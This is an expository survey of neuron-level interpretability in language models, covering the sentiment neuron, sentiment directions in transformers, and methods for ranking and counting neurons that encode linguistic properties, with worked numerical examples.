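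The neuron's control over sentiment was imperfect. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, and one opened with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Their evidence that the neuron controls sentiment is a small table of random samples. They don't report how often the sentiment came out as intended, or what happens when the value of a different neuron is fixed.

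Even so, the experiment shows that the model uses the neuron, since the neuron's value affects the text the model generates. It does not show that the model stores sentiment only there. At each step, the hidden state feeds into the gates and candidate values of all 4,096 neurons, so holding one neuron at −1 can change many others over the following characters, including any that also carry sentiment.

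### Removing the neuron from the classifier

The claim that one neuron holds nearly all the sentiment information rests on how little the other 4,095 neurons improve predictions of sentiment when added to it. They would add little if they contained no information about sentiment, but also if they duplicated the information in that neuron. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the sentiment neuron and measuring how well the others predict sentiment.

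Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original model. They trained classifiers on all the neurons, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR) and customer reviews from Amazon (CR). The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
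|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, from which Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the neuron can hinder a classifier, but the difference is too small to show much. The bottom row also qualifies the original result, because the neuron alone comes within a point of the full set of neurons on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had tested it, but falls about three points short on the three datasets of shorter texts.

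Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy was in the lower tail of the distribution. The sentiment neuron can't explain these results, because a random choice of 100 of the 4,096 neurons includes it only about 2.4 per cent of the time.

Many neurons can together predict sentiment well even if each is a weak predictor. Suppose that each neuron's average activation differs between positive and negative reviews by a quarter of its standard deviation. A threshold on one neuron then classifies about 55 per cent of reviews correctly. If the neurons' noise is independent, the sum of 100 of them separates the two groups by 2.5 standard deviations, and a threshold on the sum classifies about 89 per cent correctly. The noise in real neurons is not independent, but the example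 shows how 100 such neurons could rival the sentiment neuron. However, when Donnelly and Roegiest tested every real neuron alone, they found a few that came close to the sentiment neuron.

These results refute the claim that almost all the sentiment information is in one neuron. They don't contradict the finding that one neuron is an unusually good predictor by itself, since it takes about 100 ordinary neurons to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a dominant neuron when they trained the model again, so the original was not an accident of one training run. The new neuron was negative for positive reviews, as was the one in a reproduction by the chip company Nvidia.

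Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, and neither paper reports whether the language model itself predicts text less well without it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also questioned the use of the final cell state. When they appended the word "Wonderful" to every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all neurons fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Appending "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 per cent. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered it to 50.30 per cent. When they used each neuron's average over the whole text instead of its final value, accuracy on SST stayed near 89 per cent with either word appended. Averaging was less accurate on unaltered short reviews (88.03 per cent on SST), and the classifier gave large weights to more neurons. The extent to which sentiment appears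 to be concentrated in one neuron therefore depends partly on whether the classifier uses the final state or an average.

### One neuron or one direction?

The mLSTM's cell state has a privileged basis, but a transformer's residual stream has little reason to align sentiment with one coordinate. It can still represent sentiment along a direction d, so that the sentiment of a token with vector x is

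s = d · x

A sentiment neuron is the special case in which the direction d has only one nonzero entry. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, a family of transformers trained on general text.

They used five methods to find the sentiment direction. The simplest subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, learns the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative prompt most changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Each direction drew on many neurons.

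To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from SST that Pythia 1.4B classified correctly. They then swapped only the value of s between the two phrases, in one layer. With the direction from distributed alignment search, this reversed the model's answer in 53.5 per cent of cases. The other four directions reversed it in 12 to 17 per cent of cases, and a random direction in 0.6 per cent. Small differences between the five directions therefore greatly affect the model's behaviour.

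Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction inside a model, a test that the work on the sentiment neuron did not include. They took SST reviews with at least one comma that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, and deleted the component along d at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent (guessing would give about 50), while deleting random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent. Deleting the component only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model apparently uses commas, which have no sentiment of their own, to store the sentiment of the preceding words, much as the mLSTM's neuron shifts at the end of a sentence.

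The direction doesn't fully account for sentiment either. Tigges and colleagues suspect that it could split into directions for more specific kinds of sentiment, and that their experiments missed some of the relevant components. They also warn that distributed alignment search can overfit to its training examples.

Architecture may explain why sentiment appeared in one neuron in the mLSTM but along a direction in the transformers, as the theory of privileged bases predicts. However, the two studies are not a controlled test of that theory, because the mLSTM was trained only on product reviews and the transformers on all kinds of text. Tigges and colleagues also concentrated on the residual stream and attention heads, and did little work on MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis. A transformer could therefore have MLP neurons that respond to sentiment even though no single coordinate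 of its residual stream represents it.

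## Methods that rank neurons for a linguistic property

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron because their classifier gave it a conspicuously large weight. Neurons for tense, number or part of speech may not stand out like this, so researchers score every neuron by its estimated relevance to the property and sort the neurons by score to produce a neuron ranking. Most of these methods start from a set of words labelled for the property and every neuron's activation on each word.

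### Why nobody computes the best set

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, define the ideal result. Among all sets C of a limited size, it is the set that maximises

Σ_n log p(π_n | h_n,C)

where h_n,C contains the activations of the neurons in C on word n, π_n is the word's correct label, and p is the probability that a probe trained on those neurons gives to that label. The sum runs over words that the probe did not see in training. It is called the log-likelihood, and it is higher the more confident the probe is in the correct labels.

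Testing neurons separately is not enough, because a neuron's usefulness depends on which others are selected with it. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1 at random, and a verb is in the past tense exactly when the two values differ. Neither neuron alone gives any information about tense, but together they determine it. An exhaustive search would have to test every set of neurons, and a BERT layer with 768 neurons has about 2.2 trillion sets of five and 2^768 sets in all. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues cite a proof that selecting the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of neurons grows.

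A greedy search needs much less computation. It picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on. If each candidate set needs a newly trained probe, choosing 50 neurons out of 768 takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) reports that this took several hours on one graphics card for grammatical number in English, while methods that avoid retraining took minutes or seconds. Greedy search can also miss good sets, such as the pair of random-looking neurons above, because neither would score well alone.

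### Comparing a neuron's averages

The cheapest methods ignore combinations and score each neuron by itself. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduce one that they call Probeless because it trains no classifier. For each label z, let q(z) be the neuron's average activation over the words with that label. The neuron's score is

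r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

summed over all pairs of labels. If a neuron averages 0 on first-person verbs, 1 on second-person verbs and 3 on third-person verbs, its score for person is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. When there are only two labels, the neurons are in order of the difference between their two averages. The whole ranking requires only averaging and sorting.

This treats a given difference as equally informative in every neuron, which can go badly wrong. Suppose half the verbs in a dataset are past and half are present, and consider three neurons:

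- A averages 2.0 on past verbs and 0 on present verbs, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class.
- B averages 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- C is a copy of B with a little random noise added.

Probeless gives neuron A a score of 2.0 and neuron B a score of 0.5, so it ranks A first. But A's values for the two classes overlap heavily. If both neurons' values are normally distributed within each class, a threshold halfway between the class averages classifies 69 per cent of verbs correctly with A and 99.4 per cent with B.

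Z-normalisation corrects for the difference in scale. It replaces each activation x of a neuron with

z = (x − m) / s

where m is the neuron's average and s its standard deviation over all the words. Because s covers both classes together, it includes the gap between them. For two classes of equal size, with a gap of Δ between their averages and a standard deviation of σ within each,

s = √(σ² + Δ²/4)

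This gives 2.236 for A and 0.269 for B. The normalised differences are 2.0/2.236 ≈ 0.89 for A and 0.5/0.269 ≈ 1.86 for B, so B now ranks first. C has almost the same score as B and ranks second, even though it adds nothing to what B provides, because a method that scores neurons separately can't detect this redundancy.

Fan and colleagues propose a related correction, MeanSelect, which divides the difference by the gap between the neuron's highest and lowest activations on words with the property. Na and colleagues had already divided by a range in their measure of concept selectivity. If activations are normally distributed, their range over a thousand words per class is about 6.5 standard deviations, so A would score about 0.15 and B about 0.77. But the range depends on just two words, so a single extreme activation can move a good neuron far down the ranking.

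Fan and colleagues write the Probeless score as a neuron's average activation on words with the property minus its average activation on other words, without taking the absolute value. Read literally, that formula puts a neuron whose activation drops sharply on past-tense verbs at the bottom of the ranking for past tense, although such a neuron is as informative as one whose activation rises. The original formula ranks both neurons highly.

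### Treating a neuron as a detector

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how far the words that activate a neuron coincide with the words that have the property. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, convert each activation into a yes or no by checking whether it exceeds a threshold, and then compute

IoU = (words that are active and have the property) / (words that are active or have the property)

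Suppose 100 of 1,000 words are past-tense verbs and a neuron is active on 80 words, 60 of which are past-tense verbs. The intersection over union (IoU) is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

Mu and Andreas start from a neuron and search for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that fits it best. Fan and colleagues instead fix the concept and rank the neurons by their intersection over union (IoU) with it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also uses IoU, to compare candidate explanations in image models.

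The threshold strongly affects the result. For an image classifier, Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations as active. For a model that compares pairs of sentences, they counted every activation above zero, since the neurons came after a ReLU. With half the verbs in the past tense, the 0.5 per cent threshold would give A and B almost the same score. Even a perfect neuron would be active on only 0.5 per cent of the verbs, so its IoU could not exceed 0.01. If the top half of the activations count as active, B scores 0.99 and A 0.53.

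Average precision avoids choosing a threshold. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, use it to find what they call expert units, meaning neurons that detect a concept well by themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain the concept, and a number in the same range that don't.
2. Run the sentences through the model and keep each neuron's highest activation in each sentence, so that long and short sentences both give one number.
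3. Sort the sentences by this number, separately for each neuron.
4. Compute the area under the neuron's precision-recall curve, which measures how consistently the sentences with the concept come first.

For example, suppose three of six sentences contain the concept and a neuron ranks them 1st, 2nd and 4th. Among the sentences ranked at or above each of these positions, the fraction containing the concept is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.92. A random ranking scores about 0.5 when half of the sentences contain the concept.

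Suau and colleagues score the outputs of four linear layers in every transformer block, a total of 414,720 neurons in the large version of GPT-2. With so many candidates, some useless neurons will score well above 0.5 by chance, especially for concepts with few sentences. But a useless neuron is unlikely to reach 0.95, a level Suau and colleagues use to count experts.

The choice of negative sentences is a more serious concern. For 1,344 of the 1,641 concepts, the positive sentences contain a keyword in a particular sense and the negative ones don't contain the keyword at all. A neuron could get a perfect score for one sense of "note" by responding to the word in any sense. Only the other 297 concepts test whether a neuron distinguishes meanings, because their negative sentences contain the same word with a different meaning, such as "note" as a musical tone instead of a reminder.

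The methods give these scores in the example of the past and present verbs, if the activations follow normal distributions:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The same after z-normalisation | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| IoU, top 0.5 per cent active | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| IoU, top half active | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Z-normalisation would not change the last three rows, because it keeps each neuron's activations in the same order. It could change an IoU with a fixed threshold of zero, since subtracting the average moves some activations across the threshold. Both detector scores miss neurons that signal a property by a low activation, unless one repeats the calculation with the signs reversed.

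### Reading the weights of a probe

A linear probe combines all the neurons, so its weights can reflect what each neuron adds to the others. Dalvi and colleagues call their version linguistic correlation analysis. They train a logistic regression classifier to predict the labels by minimising

−Σ log P(l | z) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where l is a word's correct label, z is its vector of activations, and the last two sums run over all the weights θ. The middle term is the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues used, and the last is an L2 penalty. The combination is known as an elastic net.

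When two neurons, B and C, are near-duplicates, L1 regularization tends to keep only one of them, while L2 splits the weight between them. Splitting the weight makes the redundancy visible but lowers both neurons in the ranking. If B alone would have had a weight of 12 and now has 6, another neuron with a weight of 8 ranks above it.

The ranking for a single label sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights in the trained probe. For a property with many labels, such as part of speech, Dalvi and colleagues build one list step by step. They start with a small percentage p and, for each label, add the highest-weighted neurons that together make up p per cent of that label's total weight. They then raise p and add any new neurons, repeating until p reaches 100.

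Suppose four neurons have absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for nouns and 1, 1, 2 and 6 for verbs. At p = 50, the first neuron is enough for nouns and the fourth for verbs, so these two enter the list first. At p = 80, the second neuron joins for nouns and the third for verbs. So a neuron with a large share of the weight for any label ranks early, even if it is irrelevant to the other labels.

Antverg and Belinkov object that this selects the same number of neurons for every label, regardless of how many matter for it. If ten neurons matter for one label and two for another, the top ten will contain five neurons for each label, and three of the second label's five will be unimportant. They instead rank neurons by their average absolute weight across labels, which worked better in their early experiments. However, the procedure Dalvi and colleagues describe equalises each label's share of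 weight rather than its number of neurons. A label with most of its weight on two neurons should contribute only those two for many steps, so the problem should mainly arise when the weights are similarly spread out for every label.

The ranking also depends on the strength of the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues' probe for English part-of-speech tags was 94.0 per cent accurate without penalties. Setting λ₁ to 0.001 lowered its accuracy to 82.8 per cent, while setting λ₂ to 0.001 lowered it only to 93.7 per cent. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.00001 for both by hand, to balance accuracy with a selective ranking.

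Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found choosing by hand cumbersome and error-prone. They automated it by giving each pair of penalties the score

S = 0.5 (A_t − A_b) − 0.5 (A_z − A_l)

Here A_t is the probe's accuracy with all but the top 20 per cent of neurons set to zero, and A_b is its accuracy with all but the bottom 20 per cent set to zero. With all neurons, A_z is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and A_l is that of the penalised probe. Suppose one setting gives 90 per cent with the top neurons and 20 per cent with the bottom ones, and lowers overall accuracy by 1 point. It scores 34.5. A setting that gives 85 and 10 per cent has a wider gap, but if it lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, it scores only 32.5.

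This criterion favours settings for which the top neurons do much better than the bottom ones. Durrani and colleagues later use the same comparison to check their rankings, but it is weaker evidence there because they chose the penalties partly to make the gap large.

To find how many neurons a property needs, Durrani and colleagues add neurons from the top of the ranking, 1 per cent at a time, and retrain the probe after each addition. They stop when its accuracy is within a chosen margin of the accuracy with all neurons. They then check the probe's selectivity on the selected neurons, using a control task whose random labels occur with the same frequencies as the real ones.

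A probe's weight on a neuron still reflects the neuron's scale as well as its relevance. If the neuron's activations were ten times smaller, the probe would need a weight ten times larger to use them in the same way. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore suspect that weights are a less robust guide than the probe's performance. They also mention the effects of correlated neurons and of the penalties.

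In the verb example, if the noise in A and B is independent, the best linear probe without penalties gives each neuron a weight proportional to Δ/σ², which is 0.5 for A and 50 for B. This correctly ranks B first. But a penalty discourages large weights such as B's. A strong enough L1 penalty holds every weight at zero, and as one relaxes it, the first neuron to receive a weight is the one with the largest raw difference in average activation between the classes, which here is A. (For two equal classes, when all weights are zero, the slope of the average loss with respect to a neuron's weight is a quarter of that difference.) Z-normalising the activations first reverses the order, so normalisation matters for penalised probes as well as for comparisons of averages.

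### Adding one neuron at a time

Greedy selection by performance would deal with duplicates more directly, because it asks what each neuron adds to those already in the set. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues make this affordable with a probe that they train only once. They assume that the activation vectors h of words with label v follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a vector of averages μ_v and a covariance matrix Σ_v that describes how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

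p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ_v′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

where p(v) is how common the label is. If neuron B has the value 0.4, for example, it is one standard deviation below the average for past verbs and four above the average for present verbs. The value is e^7.5, or about 1,800, times more likely under the past distribution, so the probe is more than 99.9 per cent confident that the verb is past.

This probe is useful for ranking because a multivariate normal distribution stays normal when one ignores some of its dimensions. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from μ_v and the matching rows and columns from Σ_v. This requires no retraining, so the greedy search can evaluate thousands of subsets quickly.

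In the verb example, greedy selection takes B first. C is a copy of B with random noise added, so once B is in the set, C contains no further information about tense. If A's noise is independent of B's, adding A raises accuracy slightly, from 99.38 to 99.46 per cent, so greedy selection takes A second. This order works for finding a small set that predicts tense well, but not for finding every neuron that carries tense, because C comes last despite being nearly as informative as B. A researcher who ablated only B and A would leave the information in C intact.

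A covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries, far more than a few hundred labelled words can determine. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combine the data with a prior distribution, which pulls the estimate towards a matrix with no correlations between neurons. They also drop labels that occur with fewer than 100 different words. They fit the probe on one part of the data, select neurons by log-likelihood on a second part and measure performance on a third. They select 50 neurons even if the log-likelihood starts to fall before then. A neuron can improve accuracy and still lower the log-likelihood sharply by causing a few confident mistakes.

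The probe can also use differences in spread, because each label has its own covariance matrix. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on both past and present verbs, but its standard deviation is 1 for past verbs and 5 for present verbs. A value of 8 then almost certainly comes from a present verb. Probeless would give this neuron a score of zero, and a linear probe could make little use of it.

The main weakness of the Gaussian probe is that it assumes neuron activations are normally distributed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two neurons in fastText, a model that assigns each word a fixed vector, that are informative about number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution is clearly not normal. The Gaussian probe did not rank this pair highly, and the researchers found it only by using a different distribution. Adding neurons that fit the assumption poorly can also worsen the probe's predictions,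 so the researchers report the best result from any subset of the neurons chosen so far.

Stańczak and colleagues keep the single round of training but drop the normality assumption. They start from a weakness of ordinary linear probes, which learn to rely on all their inputs together and may fail when most of them are missing. Suppose a probe uses the raw values of B and C with equal weights. Their sum averages 1.0 for past verbs and 0 for present ones, so the probe places its threshold at 0.5. Setting C to zero lowers the average for past verbs to 0.5, and the probe then misclassifies about half of them, although B alone would allow 99.4 per cent accuracy.

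Their solution is to train the probe on randomly chosen subsets of neurons. At each step, they draw a few subsets, set all other neurons to zero and adjust the weights to predict the labels from what remains. The resulting weights work reasonably well for any subset, and a greedy search can then use them without retraining. Formally, the probe averages its predictions over every subset C:

p(π | h) = Σ_C p(π | C, h) p(C)

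Since this sum has 2^768 terms, they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

E_q[log p(π, C | h)] + H(q)

Here q is a distribution over subsets, trained along with the probe, and E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q. The entropy H(q) is larger when q spreads its probability over many subsets. Five random subsets were enough to estimate the average.

The probe trains on random subsets of neurons, which can be drawn in two ways. The first includes or excludes each neuron independently. If each neuron has an even chance of inclusion, nearly every subset will have between 340 and 430 of the 768 neurons, so the probe hardly ever trains on as few as ten. The second picks a subset size at random and then picks the neurons, so small subsets come up regularly. In tests on 29 properties in six languages, both versions generally extracted more information about the property from the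 selected neurons than the Gaussian probe or the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues, with the second version slightly ahead. The search for neurons is still greedy and can miss neurons that are useful only together.

### Ranking neurons without labels

Labelled data limits all these methods to properties that someone has thought to annotate. Dalvi and colleagues also propose cross-model correlation, which needs only text. It assumes that if a neuron matters for the model's task, other models trained on the same task will develop a similar neuron. They split their translation data into three equal parts and trained a model on each, with the same architecture but different starting weights. They then ran all the models over the same words and gave neuron j of model i the score

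score(i, j) = max ρ(neuron j of model i, neuron j′ of model i′)

where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations, and the maximum is over all neurons j′ in all the other models i′.

Suppose a second model has its own versions of A and B, which share only the tense of the verb with the originals and have independent noise. The correlation between the two versions of a neuron is then

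ρ = (Δ²/4) / (σ² + Δ²/4)

or 0.20 for A and 0.86 for B. The method would rank B first with no information about tense, and z-normalisation would make no difference, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. C would score almost as high as B.

As written, the formula gives high scores only to positive correlations. It could therefore miss relevant neurons, because whether a neuron's activation rises or falls with a property is often arbitrary. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the sentiment model, for instance, the new sentiment neuron was negative for positive reviews. Taking the absolute value of ρ would solve this.

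The assumption that similar neurons will appear in different models is better founded for vectors with a privileged basis, such as the LSTM states that Dalvi and colleagues studied. Two transformers could encode the same information along different axes in their residual streams, so that no single neuron in one would match a neuron in the other. A low score would then be a poor indication of whether the information matters. The method also requires several trained models, which can be expensive.

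The method uses no labels, so a high score does not show what a neuron encodes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Bau and colleagues that also looked for neurons correlated across models, and found interpretable ones among them only by manual examination.

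## What the rankings found, and how far they can be trusted

Researchers can use a neuron ranking to estimate how concentrated a property is by counting how many of the top neurons a probe needs to predict it. The count is often small, but those neurons aren't necessarily special, because neurons from the bottom of the ranking, or chosen at random, sometimes predict the property nearly as well.

### Determiners and nouns

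Closed word classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, have few members and rarely gain new ones. Nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes. Dalvi and colleagues compared the two kinds in the encoders of their LSTM translation models, which have 2,000 neurons. For each label, they counted how many of the highest-weighted neurons it took to reach 25 per cent of the label's total weight in the probe.

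Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons each, while the full stop and question adverbs such as "where" took fewer than ten. Among labels for meaning, the months of the year took only a couple of neurons, but locations took many. Some top neurons were easy to interpret. Nine of the ten words that most activated one of them were months, and the other was "presidential". Another neuron had high positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated".

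Related labels shared neurons. All forms of adjectives had some neurons in common, and comparatives and superlatives also had some of their own. A neuron for the future tense in one tag set matched several neurons for particular future forms in a more detailed set. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the labels overlap, since every third-person future verb is also a future verb. A neuron that separates future verbs from other words would therefore help predict both labels, even if the model represented no hierarchy.

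The difference between closed and open classes may also partly reflect vocabulary size. A probe can recognise English determiners, but not nouns, by identifying a handful of words. A few neurons that respond to "the" and "a" would therefore make determiners look concentrated even if the model had no general representation of them. In these data, a baseline that uses only word identity, giving each word its most frequent tag, was right for 91.6 per cent of English words, compared with 93.5 per cent for the probe on the translation model. For detailed French word forms, the probe was less accurate than the baseline (88.0 against 89.5 per cent).

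### How many neurons a task needs

Durrani and colleagues asked how many neurons a whole labelling task requires. They compared ELMo, T-ELMo (a transformer version of ELMo), BERT, and XLNet. XLNet is a transformer of BERT's size that learns to predict words in varying orders. For each model, they trained a single probe on the neurons of all layers.

There were four tasks. Part-of-speech tagging is the simplest. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, for example as a location or an event. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with the words around it, which is close to parsing the sentence. These are the numbers of top-ranked neurons that brought a retrained probe within about half a point of its accuracy with all neurons:

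| Task | ELMo | T-ELMo | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 368 | 430 | 400 | 400 |
| Semantic tags | 307 | 716 | 400 | 400 |
| Chunking | 983 | 860 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CCG supertags | 1,014 | 2,365 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All neurons | 3,072 | 7,168 | 9,984 | 9,984 |

Syntax required more neurons than parts of speech in every model. The probe was also less able to memorise words when it used only the selected neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 points with all neurons to 31.7 with the top 400, while accuracy barely changed. Some of this rise would probably occur with any 400 neurons, because a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights for memorising words.

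The exact numbers depend heavily on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Durrani and colleagues repeated the selection with a margin of two points. In the same year, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for the smallest sets that keep at least 97 per cent of the full accuracy, using the same ranking method. The results for BERT were:

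| Task | Within 0.5 points | Within 2 points | At least 97% of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 250 | 290 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 250 | 330 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 600 | 750 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 698 | 330 |

The number of neurons needed for CCG supertags falls from 1,500 to 330. CCG needs more neurons than chunking under the two stricter criteria but fewer than half as many under the third. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the criterion may not explain the whole change. The estimates are also imprecise within a single study. The search selected 1,500 neurons to stay within half a point of the accuracy of the probe with all neurons, but on the test data a probe with 698 was only 0.43 points less accurate. Both studies found that a small fraction of the network is enough, but the counts are too unstable to rank tasks by complexity.

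### Layers and sharing

The top neurons for parts of speech and word meaning came mainly from lower layers, and those for syntax from higher ones. BERT was the exception, with top neurons in every layer. This broadly agrees with earlier work that trained a separate probe on each layer, but Durrani and colleagues argue that their single probe distinguishes the layers more clearly. In the earlier work, T-ELMo's first layer was the best for parts of speech, but the second and third were almost as accurate. With the single probe, most of the top neurons came from the first layer.

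That sharper answer may come partly from the probe, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. If a neuron in layer 1 predicts the label slightly better than its near-copy in layer 2, a probe with an L1 penalty can put most of the weight on layer 1 even though both layers contain the information.

Durrani and colleagues also report that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to single labels. XLNet needed about as many neurons in total as BERT but far fewer per label. For example, if a task has 40 labels and uses 400 neurons in total, labels that use 10 neurons each don't have to share any, but if they use 50 each, a neuron serves five labels on average. If XLNet's neurons are this specialised, it should be easier to find the ones that handle a given property. However, a stronger L1 penalty would also reduce the number of neurons per label, so some of the difference between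 models could come from the probes.

### Grammar in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their Gaussian probe to compare the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors. They tested grammatical properties such as tense, case and gender in 36 languages. They preferred a measure of information to accuracy because accuracy can mislead when one label is very common. In Latin, for example, their probe was right slightly more than 65 per cent of the time on average, but always guessing the most common label would have done as well.

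Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about a label that the neurons remove:

[H(V) − H(V | h)] / H(V)

Here V is the label, h is the vector of selected neurons and H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If past and present verbs are equally common, H(V) is 1 bit. If the probe's uncertainty given the neurons is 0.7 bits, the score is 0.3. The true share could be higher because the probe may be imperfect. The Latin score was close to zero.

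Averaged over languages and properties, the best two fastText neurons scored 0.306, about twice as much as the best two in BERT, though in the Indic languages BERT's best two were more informative. With 50 neurons each, the average gap shrank to 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that about 10 neurons are enough for any of the properties in fastText and about 35 of the 768 in BERT. Their paper reports that in some cases two neurons carry half as much information as 50, which does not support the occasional claim that two are enough for fastText.

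Privileged bases don't explain this difference. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, so there is no architectural reason for grammatical properties to line up with fastText's coordinates, yet a few coordinates were enough.

### Why a small set may not be special

A few dozen neurons that each predict a property weakly can together be enough to predict it, even in a model that spreads the property perfectly evenly, much as random sets of 100 neurons were enough to predict sentiment. In such a model, any other set of the same size would do just as well. Showing that a property is concentrated therefore also requires showing that other sets of the same size do much worse.

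Dalvi and colleagues tested this with neurons from the bottom of their rankings. They first kept the original probe and set all but the selected neurons to zero, and then trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech, in per cent:

| Model and test | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, original probe | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 |
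| Translation model, new probe | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Language model, original probe | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Language model, new probe | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 |

The original probe is almost bound to do badly with the bottom neurons, because the ranking puts neurons there when the probe gives them little weight. The new probe is a better test of what the neurons encode. In the translation model, it recovers most of the accuracy from the bottom neurons. The top neurons still do better, so the ranking is informative, but many others also carry information about parts of speech. The gap between top and bottom is larger in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models may spread information more widely, or that the difference arises because their translation encoder processes text in both directions and their language model in only one.

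For syntax, the ranking sometimes made little difference. When Durrani and colleagues kept 20 per cent of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero, the original probe for CCG supertags scored 75.1 per cent with the top neurons and 71.1 per cent with random ones. For parts of speech, the scores were 90.2 and 28.5 per cent. They attribute the small gap for CCG to information that is more widely distributed across neurons and therefore redundant.

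### What "85 per cent redundant" means

The 2020 study by Dalvi and colleagues measured redundancy directly and reported that 85 per cent of BERT's neurons are redundant. They recorded all 9,984 neurons on about 44,000 words of text and computed the correlation ρ between every pair. They then defined the distance between two neurons as

1 − |ρ|

so that neurons which always rise and fall together, or always move in opposite directions, have a distance of 0. A clustering program repeatedly merged the closest groups of neurons until the average distance between the remaining groups exceeded a chosen threshold. Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron from each cluster, discarded the others and trained new classifiers on what was left.

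They tried this on eleven tasks: the four labelling tasks above and seven that involve classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

Many neurons grouped in the same cluster as "redundant" may behave quite differently. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The result shows that about 1,500 of BERT's neurons contain enough information for these tasks, but not that the other 8,500 merely repeat them. A comparison with 1,500 neurons chosen completely at random would show how much the clustering itself contributes.

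At a stricter threshold of 0.3, neurons in the same cluster typically have correlations of 0.7 or more. About 95 per cent of these clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. One would expect this if each layer makes small changes to a vector that the residual connections carry forward.

The paper also reports that at least 92 per cent of neurons are redundant for any particular task, counting both those that are irrelevant to the task and those that repeat others. This figure comes from the sets of neurons that keep 97 per cent of the full accuracy. The largest set for BERT had 750 neurons, or 7.5 per cent of the network. This criterion allows a loss of up to 3 per cent, although the paper's introduction says that one can remove the other neurons "without any loss" in performance.

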